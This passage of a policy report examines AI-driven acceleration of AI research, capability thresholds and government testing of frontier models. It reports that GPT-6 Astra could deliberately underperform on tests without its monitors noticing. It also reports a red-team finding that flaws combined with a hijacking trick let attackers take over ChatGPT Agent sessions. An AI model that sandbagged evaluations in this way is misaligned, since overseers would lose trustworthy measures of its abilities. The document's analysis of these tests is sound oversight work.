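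Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in skills whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in general usefulness. Hacking and cryptanalysis draw on those skills, so intelligence agencies could face rapid change while most employers see little.

### What could break the loop

Computing power is one limit on automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If agents propose ten times as many experiments, a lab must find ten times as many chips or decide which experiments to skip.

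An episode in August 2026 suggests that OpenAI already had more experiments to run than its chips could handle. The company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities, and computing for that class of models fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reported that researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, making up for about 85% of the fall. The company expects computing to become a more important limit as AI agents remove other limits.

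Experiments also take time. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so a quick test on a small model can miss them. Faster programming doesn't shorten a training run that occupies a data centre for weeks.

The loop will also slow down if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect this imbalance to produce "growth spurts" that fade unless AI also learns to improve the other part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar imbalance at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

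The remaining limit is judgement about which questions are worthwhile, when an approach is a dead end, and when the evidence is good enough. Such judgement is hard to measure because no program can mark the answer.

### Two research questions that agents could not answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents' judgement by giving them the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, could grade the results.

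An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two research questions, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. Its task was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

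The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Of the 11 who answered a survey question beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

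Both authors said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The agents then abandoned the most ambitious ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether they would work. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had access to an AI reviewer. In fifteen rounds of revision it never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their scores to train models in research judgement, as they now use software tests to train them in programming. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this would work, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have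 given the same verdicts.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results were not close, and the researchers saw nearly all of the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have released stronger models since.

It is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. Agents have already beaten people at narrower work, such as training a small language model to a set standard in less time. If companies advance mostly by improving measurable results, poor judgement will slow the loop less than these two failures suggest. There is also some evidence that judgement is improving. In a test by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from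 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But a single decision is a much smaller test than a six-day project.

### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, no AI involvement, to 5, full autonomy. At level 3, "collaborates", the model does large parts of a job under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it does most of the job from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

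The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model may misjudge how much help a person gave. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could allow an independent check.

The index doesn't measure speed either. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to supervise Claude's work, or it could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead.

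OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on them. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how much research gets done.

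But OpenAI also reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once, and that agents did very little high-level planning. Like an intern, an agent that often needs help can still be useful, but a company can't run thousands of these agents without enough people to help them.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers when surveying staff about how much AI speeds up their work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. The review covers models only up to Opus 4.6, so it doesn't apply to Mythos Preview.

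### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to combine such evidence into one estimate. They define algorithmic efficiency as how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level, and then multiply three quantities:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from model ability) × (model ability gained from efficiency)

Each quantity measures how strongly one thing responds to another. If the product is above 1, acceleration can sustain itself.

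Past data suggest that 1% more research effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency, which adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by another 1%. A full point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

The estimate of the actual gain starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, an initial 1% improvement leads to further improvements of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop would more than double the effect of an outside improvement, such as hiring more researchers, but progress would fade without new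 outside improvements.

The estimate is rough, and changing one assumption can reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 19% | 15% |
| The total gain was less than twofold | under 5% | 15% |
| Efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

The second row matters because the benefit has probably grown recently. Programmers got little from AI in early 2025 and much more a year later, so an average over the whole period may understate the loop's current strength. The tenfold growth rate in the last row is the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list.

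The third row seems more realistic than the fourfold survey figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. With a gain that small, the feedback loop would not reach even the 7% threshold, unless most of the gain was recent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. That seems right, although the feedback could be only slightly too weak.

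The recent speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's scores is consistent with a strengthening loop, but also with the company buying more computers or catching up with its competitors. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need to know how much computing power AI companies use for agents that do research, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the evidence for depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

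Forecasts differ too. In METR's pilot study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because such a system could exist without research speeding up threefold.

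### What reasoning can and can't supply for weapons

A reasoning model can help with the parts of weapons science that people do on paper or a computer. It can explain published research, plan a project, do calculations, write simulation code and suggest why an experiment failed. It can't provide controlled materials or a laboratory. It also can't give a beginner hands-on skill, much of which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words.

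Nuclear weapons show how much materials matter. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and experts reportedly judged their design workable. Capable people have therefore been able to design a bomb on paper for about 60 years, but few countries have built one, largely because the nuclear material is hard to produce or obtain.

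Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and trained scientists, but a lack of skill still held it back. It killed people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a nerve agent, but its attempts to use biological agents caused no known deaths. Better advice might have helped, or the cult might still have failed at the practical work. This uncertainty is the main reason to test whether models improve people's laboratory work as well as their exam answers.

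A model that saves months of calculation might be more useful to a government with its own weapons laboratories than to a novice, because the government already has materials, equipment and experienced staff. The American laboratories evidently see some value in such help, since in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories. No public trial seems to have measured how much models help such experts with weapons work.

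### The laboratory trial of novices

The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of biology tasks that stood in for more worrying work with viruses.

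In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The result doesn't suggest that the models helped novices finish, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

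The separate tasks provide more information because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the data are also consistent with a small harm or with AI more than doubling the chance of success.

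The models in the trial are now old. Their successors can handle much longer software tasks, but that is weak evidence of whether they can help a beginner whose cells keep dying. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so citing this one as evidence about current models means assuming that their help with lab work has improved little since. Developers have nonetheless set thresholds for chemical and biological abilities, and they add safeguards when a model reaches them.

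### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

Private companies can't properly test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons on their own. American law treats much of the information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. A company can ask a model a question but may have no cleared expert who knows the answer, and an official could reveal a secret by confirming a correct answer.

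In early 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in its system cards, which describe a model's tests, that its nuclear evaluations used only unclassified information. It said a comprehensive assessment would require the US Energy Department's help. Anthropic began working in 2024 with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, and government specialists tested Claude in a classified setting. A presidential memorandum in October 2024 directed the department to develop the ability to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks.

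In August 2025 Anthropic and the agency described a filter they had built together to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The agency could provide general warning signs for the filter without revealing weapons secrets. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well the filter recognises worrying conversations, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. The agency has not published what its specialists found on that question.

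## Which capability thresholds officials and developers use

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra testing, safeguards or restrictions apply. An ideal threshold would let a developer predict whether a model will cross it, and would separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Existing thresholds tend to do one of these well and the other badly.

### Compute, test scores, attacks and uplift

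Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. A developer can calculate it before training from the number of chips, their speed and the planned weeks of use. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do, and it gets worse every year. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^24 three years later. Distillation can also produce strong models with little training compute, and the total excludes compute used after training, such as when a user has the model attempt one problem a hundred times.

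A benchmark score measures ability more directly, but a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two hacking tests because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Claude Mythos Preview had taken full control in 21 of 41 cases. Part of Astra's score may come from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled in the same software. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws.

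Scores can also depend on how the tester counts refusals. On a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. The threshold, based on experts' answers, was 80%. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, at least when researchers pushed it to.

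Testers can instead ask a model to carry out a realistic attack. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and some ordinary research tools, and asked it to break in without hints. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. If they had stopped at 29 hours, they would have overstated what the model had done. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. Success in a simulation such as AISI's undefended networks doesn't show whether a model would succeed against a well-defended network.

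Officials mostly worry about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Uplift is the hardest of the four to measure. The 2025 laboratory trial needed 153 novices and produced only nine successes, so a developer can hardly run a conclusive trial before every release. The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If that group has last year's models, each new model may add only a little, even though the total increase over several years is large. For one threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

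### American thresholds before 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. The order described the models of concern by their abilities, including automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The compute threshold was a stand-in for these abilities until the Commerce Department could write a better technical definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts, before the department had finished its reporting rules. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold.

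A national security memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to test AI models but set no level at which a model would fail. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models. The NSA had to develop classified tests of cyber ability, and the Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The Trump administration ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's revoked executive order on AI and renamed the institute CAISI, but government testing continued.

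In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an export rule on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to most countries if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone abroad could already download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

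### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June 2026, replaced compute with a secret test of ability. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the system, in consultation with other offices.

Clause 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order defines neither "advanced" nor "cyber capabilities". Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when the government sets standards.

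The same clause gives the decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The wording is slightly ambiguous because "such a determination" follows a phrase about determining the threshold, so it could mean only that the director sets the level. Most commentators think the director also decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the director doing both, because nobody outside could catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

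The NSA reportedly uses Mythos for its own work. Its director therefore has a conflict of interest in deciding which models the government may see early, because the agency benefits from early access. A civilian assessor wouldn't have that conflict, but it would know less about which attacks matter.

Clause 3(b) creates a voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government may then choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no public trigger, such as a compute total, that developers could use to determine when to come forward.

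Under clause 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the clause doesn't restrict the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Associated Press reported. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the directive as an export control order. The government could thus restrict a model without any published threshold.

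Voluntary participation may also become hard to refuse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to other companies' models.

Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government therefore doesn't necessarily want to keep covered models off the market. The order has no threshold for biology, nuclear weapons or AI research.

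Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House has since said the framework is complete but will not disclose what is in it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark could stop adversaries from using it to learn which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that researchers, journalists and smaller companies can't find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less critical. It describes the tests mainly as a way to give the government a head start and doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. It also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top American models. An equally capable foreign open-weight model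 would then not be vetted.

De Mooy proposes a compromise in which officials would publish a simple compute or capability screen, so that developers know when to expect a review, but keep the detailed attack tests secret. Export rules for encryption have long had public thresholds, such as the length of a key in bits, while the government's own methods of assessment stayed classified. The screen would need frequent updating, but smaller companies could use it to find out whether to expect a review, which they can't do now.

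### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI publishes the wording of its thresholds, which makes its decisions easier to criticise. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High cyber level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

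A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026. In August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concludes that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. The company began releasing Astra two days later, with tighter limits on advanced hacking work. Reaching Critical therefore leads to stronger safeguards but doesn't prevent release.

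The evidence for a Critical rating is strong, although it doesn't exactly match the threshold's wording. Besides the browser attack, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, gave it 226 tasks on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and its attacks included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But in Irregular's tests, Astra had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest tasks.

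One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and the framework doesn't define "hardened" precisely enough to resolve the conflict between the two sets of test results, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. Declaring the level too early wastes the company's time and money, but declaring it too late could leave a dangerous model poorly protected, so it was sensible to err on the early side. The announcement also advertised the model's power, which is a reason to give outside testers a say in the decision.

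### Anthropic's weapons and research thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace rare expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs no longer needs one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

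According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the policy, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The company concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of that decision, found that it rested mostly on experts' judgments of the model's advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the relevant tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually optimistic or pessimistic expert could change the result. A large trial would be better evidence, but such rare specialists are hard to recruit in large numbers.

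If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would be committed to extending protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses and sharing warning signs with policymakers. It recommends that the whole industry also secure model weights well enough to withstand attackers with large budgets and staffs, but says it can't promise to meet that standard on its own.

The research threshold concerns AI speeding up its own development. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic would count a doubled rate of progress as dramatic, compared with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

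Progress doubles when one year brings the gains that would normally take two. If a normal year triples both computing and efficiency, for a ninefold gain, then doubled progress means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. This is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling one input, such as researchers' effort, doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling progress.

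METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have lately risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which is just below this threshold, though the confidence interval extends well above it. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may therefore depend on what caused the acceleration, and outsiders lack the data to establish that. If automated research explains little of it, Anthropic does not meet the second part of the test, even if its scores are rising three times as fast as before. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer.

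Anthropic has already had difficulty judging a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Its rewritten policy, which took effect two weeks later, has no such lower threshold, although Anthropic says in it that adding an earlier or more easily measured one may be sensible.

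Anthropic's policy has no comparable threshold for hacking. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes the company as saying that cyber operations "require significant investigation". The 2026 thresholds concern weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. So when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, it did so at its own discretion. The company addresses some legal duties, including those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

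### Cyber offence under European rules

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers of models in either group must assess and reduce the risks. Levi and colleagues note that the AI Act, unlike the American order, carries significant penalties.

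The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 helps developers show that they comply. It lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that developers must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence here includes enabling less skilled people to carry out sophisticated attacks and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

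But the code lets developers define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. The EU can require OpenAI to have a cyber threshold and explain it, but has set no common level of hacking ability at which a model becomes unacceptable. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold while a similar model stays below another's.

### GPT-6 Astra against each threshold

| Threshold | Public evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Crossed? |
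|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (2023 order, California) | Number of chips, but apparently no total | Very probably |
| 10^25 operations (EU) | The same | Almost certainly |
| Covered frontier model (US) | Apparently no announcement | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Critical level, cyber | OpenAI's and Irregular's tests | Yes, in OpenAI's judgment |
| OpenAI's Critical level, biology | Below the line on all four current indicators | Apparently not |
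| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Apparently no test by Anthropic's method | Unknown |
| Anthropic's doubled rate of progress | OpenAI's internal index | Probably not |

Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. If each could perform 10^15 operations a second and training used 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. Frontier training often takes months, so Astra very probably passed both, but a chip count can't prove it because the run could have been short or used only some of the chips for much of the time.

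The public can't tell whether Astra is a covered frontier model, which is the question that matters most for American policy. It very likely is, because officials drew up the order after Mythos Preview had alarmed the Treasury secretary, and Astra far outscored that model on ExploitBench. But the NSA's threshold could depend on classified targets that no public benchmark resembles. The list of participants is also secret. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but didn't say which companies were taking part. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies the following week, amid criticism of how little they had revealed about the tests.

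The biology results don't translate easily into Anthropic's terms because CB-1 and CB-2 depend on how much Astra would help a particular team, which none of the tests measure. Of four tests for OpenAI's lower biological level, Astra beat the expert-based threshold on two and missed it on one. On the fourth, the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for the Critical level after internal discussions, and a survey of 14 outside experts informed the three newest. Astra fell well short of those three and came closer to the fourth, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

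The closest public evidence on the research threshold is OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, which has risen about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's own index for the industry, far short of a doubling. However, Anthropic's test compares progress with a period when AI contributed little to research. Programmers were already using AI tools by late 2024, so the right baseline might be lower than Epoch's recent figure.

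### No public threshold for mathematics or cryptanalysis

None of these public thresholds covers mathematical or cryptanalytic ability as such, and no other appears to do so. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a prominent Chinese framework, sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk in seven areas. These include cyber offence, weapons, self-replication and automated AI research, but not mathematics or cryptanalysis.

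Some thresholds might cover cryptanalysis indirectly. The NSA has the right experts and could include it under "advanced cyber capabilities", but the benchmark is classified. A practical method of forging digital signatures could count as a new attack strategy under OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices would not, because it needs far too much computing to break into anything. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Those might include cryptanalysis, but for now the company tests only for AI research.

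The exploit-based thresholds count only working attacks, which leaves a serious gap. A mathematical weakness in an encryption method can matter years before anyone can use it, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages and replacing the method takes a long time. A threshold that is met only when a model produces a practical attack on a standard cipher would come too late to help.

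A general mathematics score wouldn't provide the missing threshold. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that it can solve difficult problems with known answers, but not that it can find a new weakness in a cipher. A threshold that restricted every model useful to mathematicians would also be hard to justify.

Testers could instead measure how much a model reduces the work needed to attack shortened ciphers or new candidates that nobody depends on yet. Anthropic's July results on seven-round AES and HAWK were of this kind. Experts would still have to decide how large an improvement matters, since even an 800-fold gain on shortened AES did not make it feasible to break the full cipher. They would also need new ciphers, because a model may have been trained on every published attack on the old ones.

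## How agencies test models and limit who can use them

US law does not require developers to let the government test a model before release, so testing starts with an agreement between a company and an agency. The government has restricted models without such an agreement. In June 2026 an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own models at officials' request.

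### From the agreement to the findings

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, test their new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The administration did not disclose the terms.

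By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre a version with reduced safeguards, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Testers want this version because the public one may refuse to build an exploit, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have built it. Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without the company's filters.

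CAISI can call on the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) for expertise it lacks. The Biden administration set up the taskforce in November 2024, though *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as new. The article lists the taskforce's members as the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's tests focus on cyber security, biology and chemical weapons, and it had not said which benchmarks it would use.

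Some of these tests have to run on classified computers. To find out whether a model can detect a flaw that the government is keeping secret, for example, an agency can't describe the flaw to a model on a company's ordinary servers. The company has to accept that its model's weights will leave its own data centres. In spring 2026 General Rudd created a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command, led by a Cyber Command officer, to assess how to run commercial models on classified networks, according to a Politico report cited in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

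Testers then tell the developer what they found. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A model's skill at hacking is harder to address because the company can't patch it out, though it can add filters or limit who uses the model.

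In May, officials were not blocking releases, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* predicted that the reviews would influence how and when models reached the public. By the end of June, the government was influencing both.

### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evaluation combined nine public benchmarks, covering cyber security, programming, mathematics, the natural sciences and abstract reasoning, with an in-house test called PortBench. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line tools (programs run by typing instructions) in a different programming language. A model is less likely to have seen the answers to an in-house test during training.

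CAISI can use the combined score to compare American and Chinese models on one chart over time. An official can then estimate how far behind a Chinese model is by finding the date when the best American model had the same score. But the estimate depends on the mix of tests. A model that is good at programming and poor at science might be a year behind on the combined score but only a few months behind at finding software flaws, which is the gap the NSA would care more about.

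### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the executive order on covered frontier models, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had already disagreed about who should test models, according to a Washington Post story cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026).

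Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised objections in a 26 June letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked that CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers. In its reports on DeepSeek, CAISI had also compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security weaknesses in the Chinese models.

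His argument for publishing test results is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run the same public benchmarks, so publishing its scores reveals little. But attackers could use a report on an unreleased American model, tested with its safeguards off, to learn what they will soon be able to do with it. Officials could keep reports of that kind secret and still publish results for open-weight models.

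Agencies have apparently not tested models or limited who can use them. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, now called CAISI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. In April a new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

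Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or play down findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't compare the centre's findings from before and after the change as long as it publishes nothing.

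### Access to "all the models"

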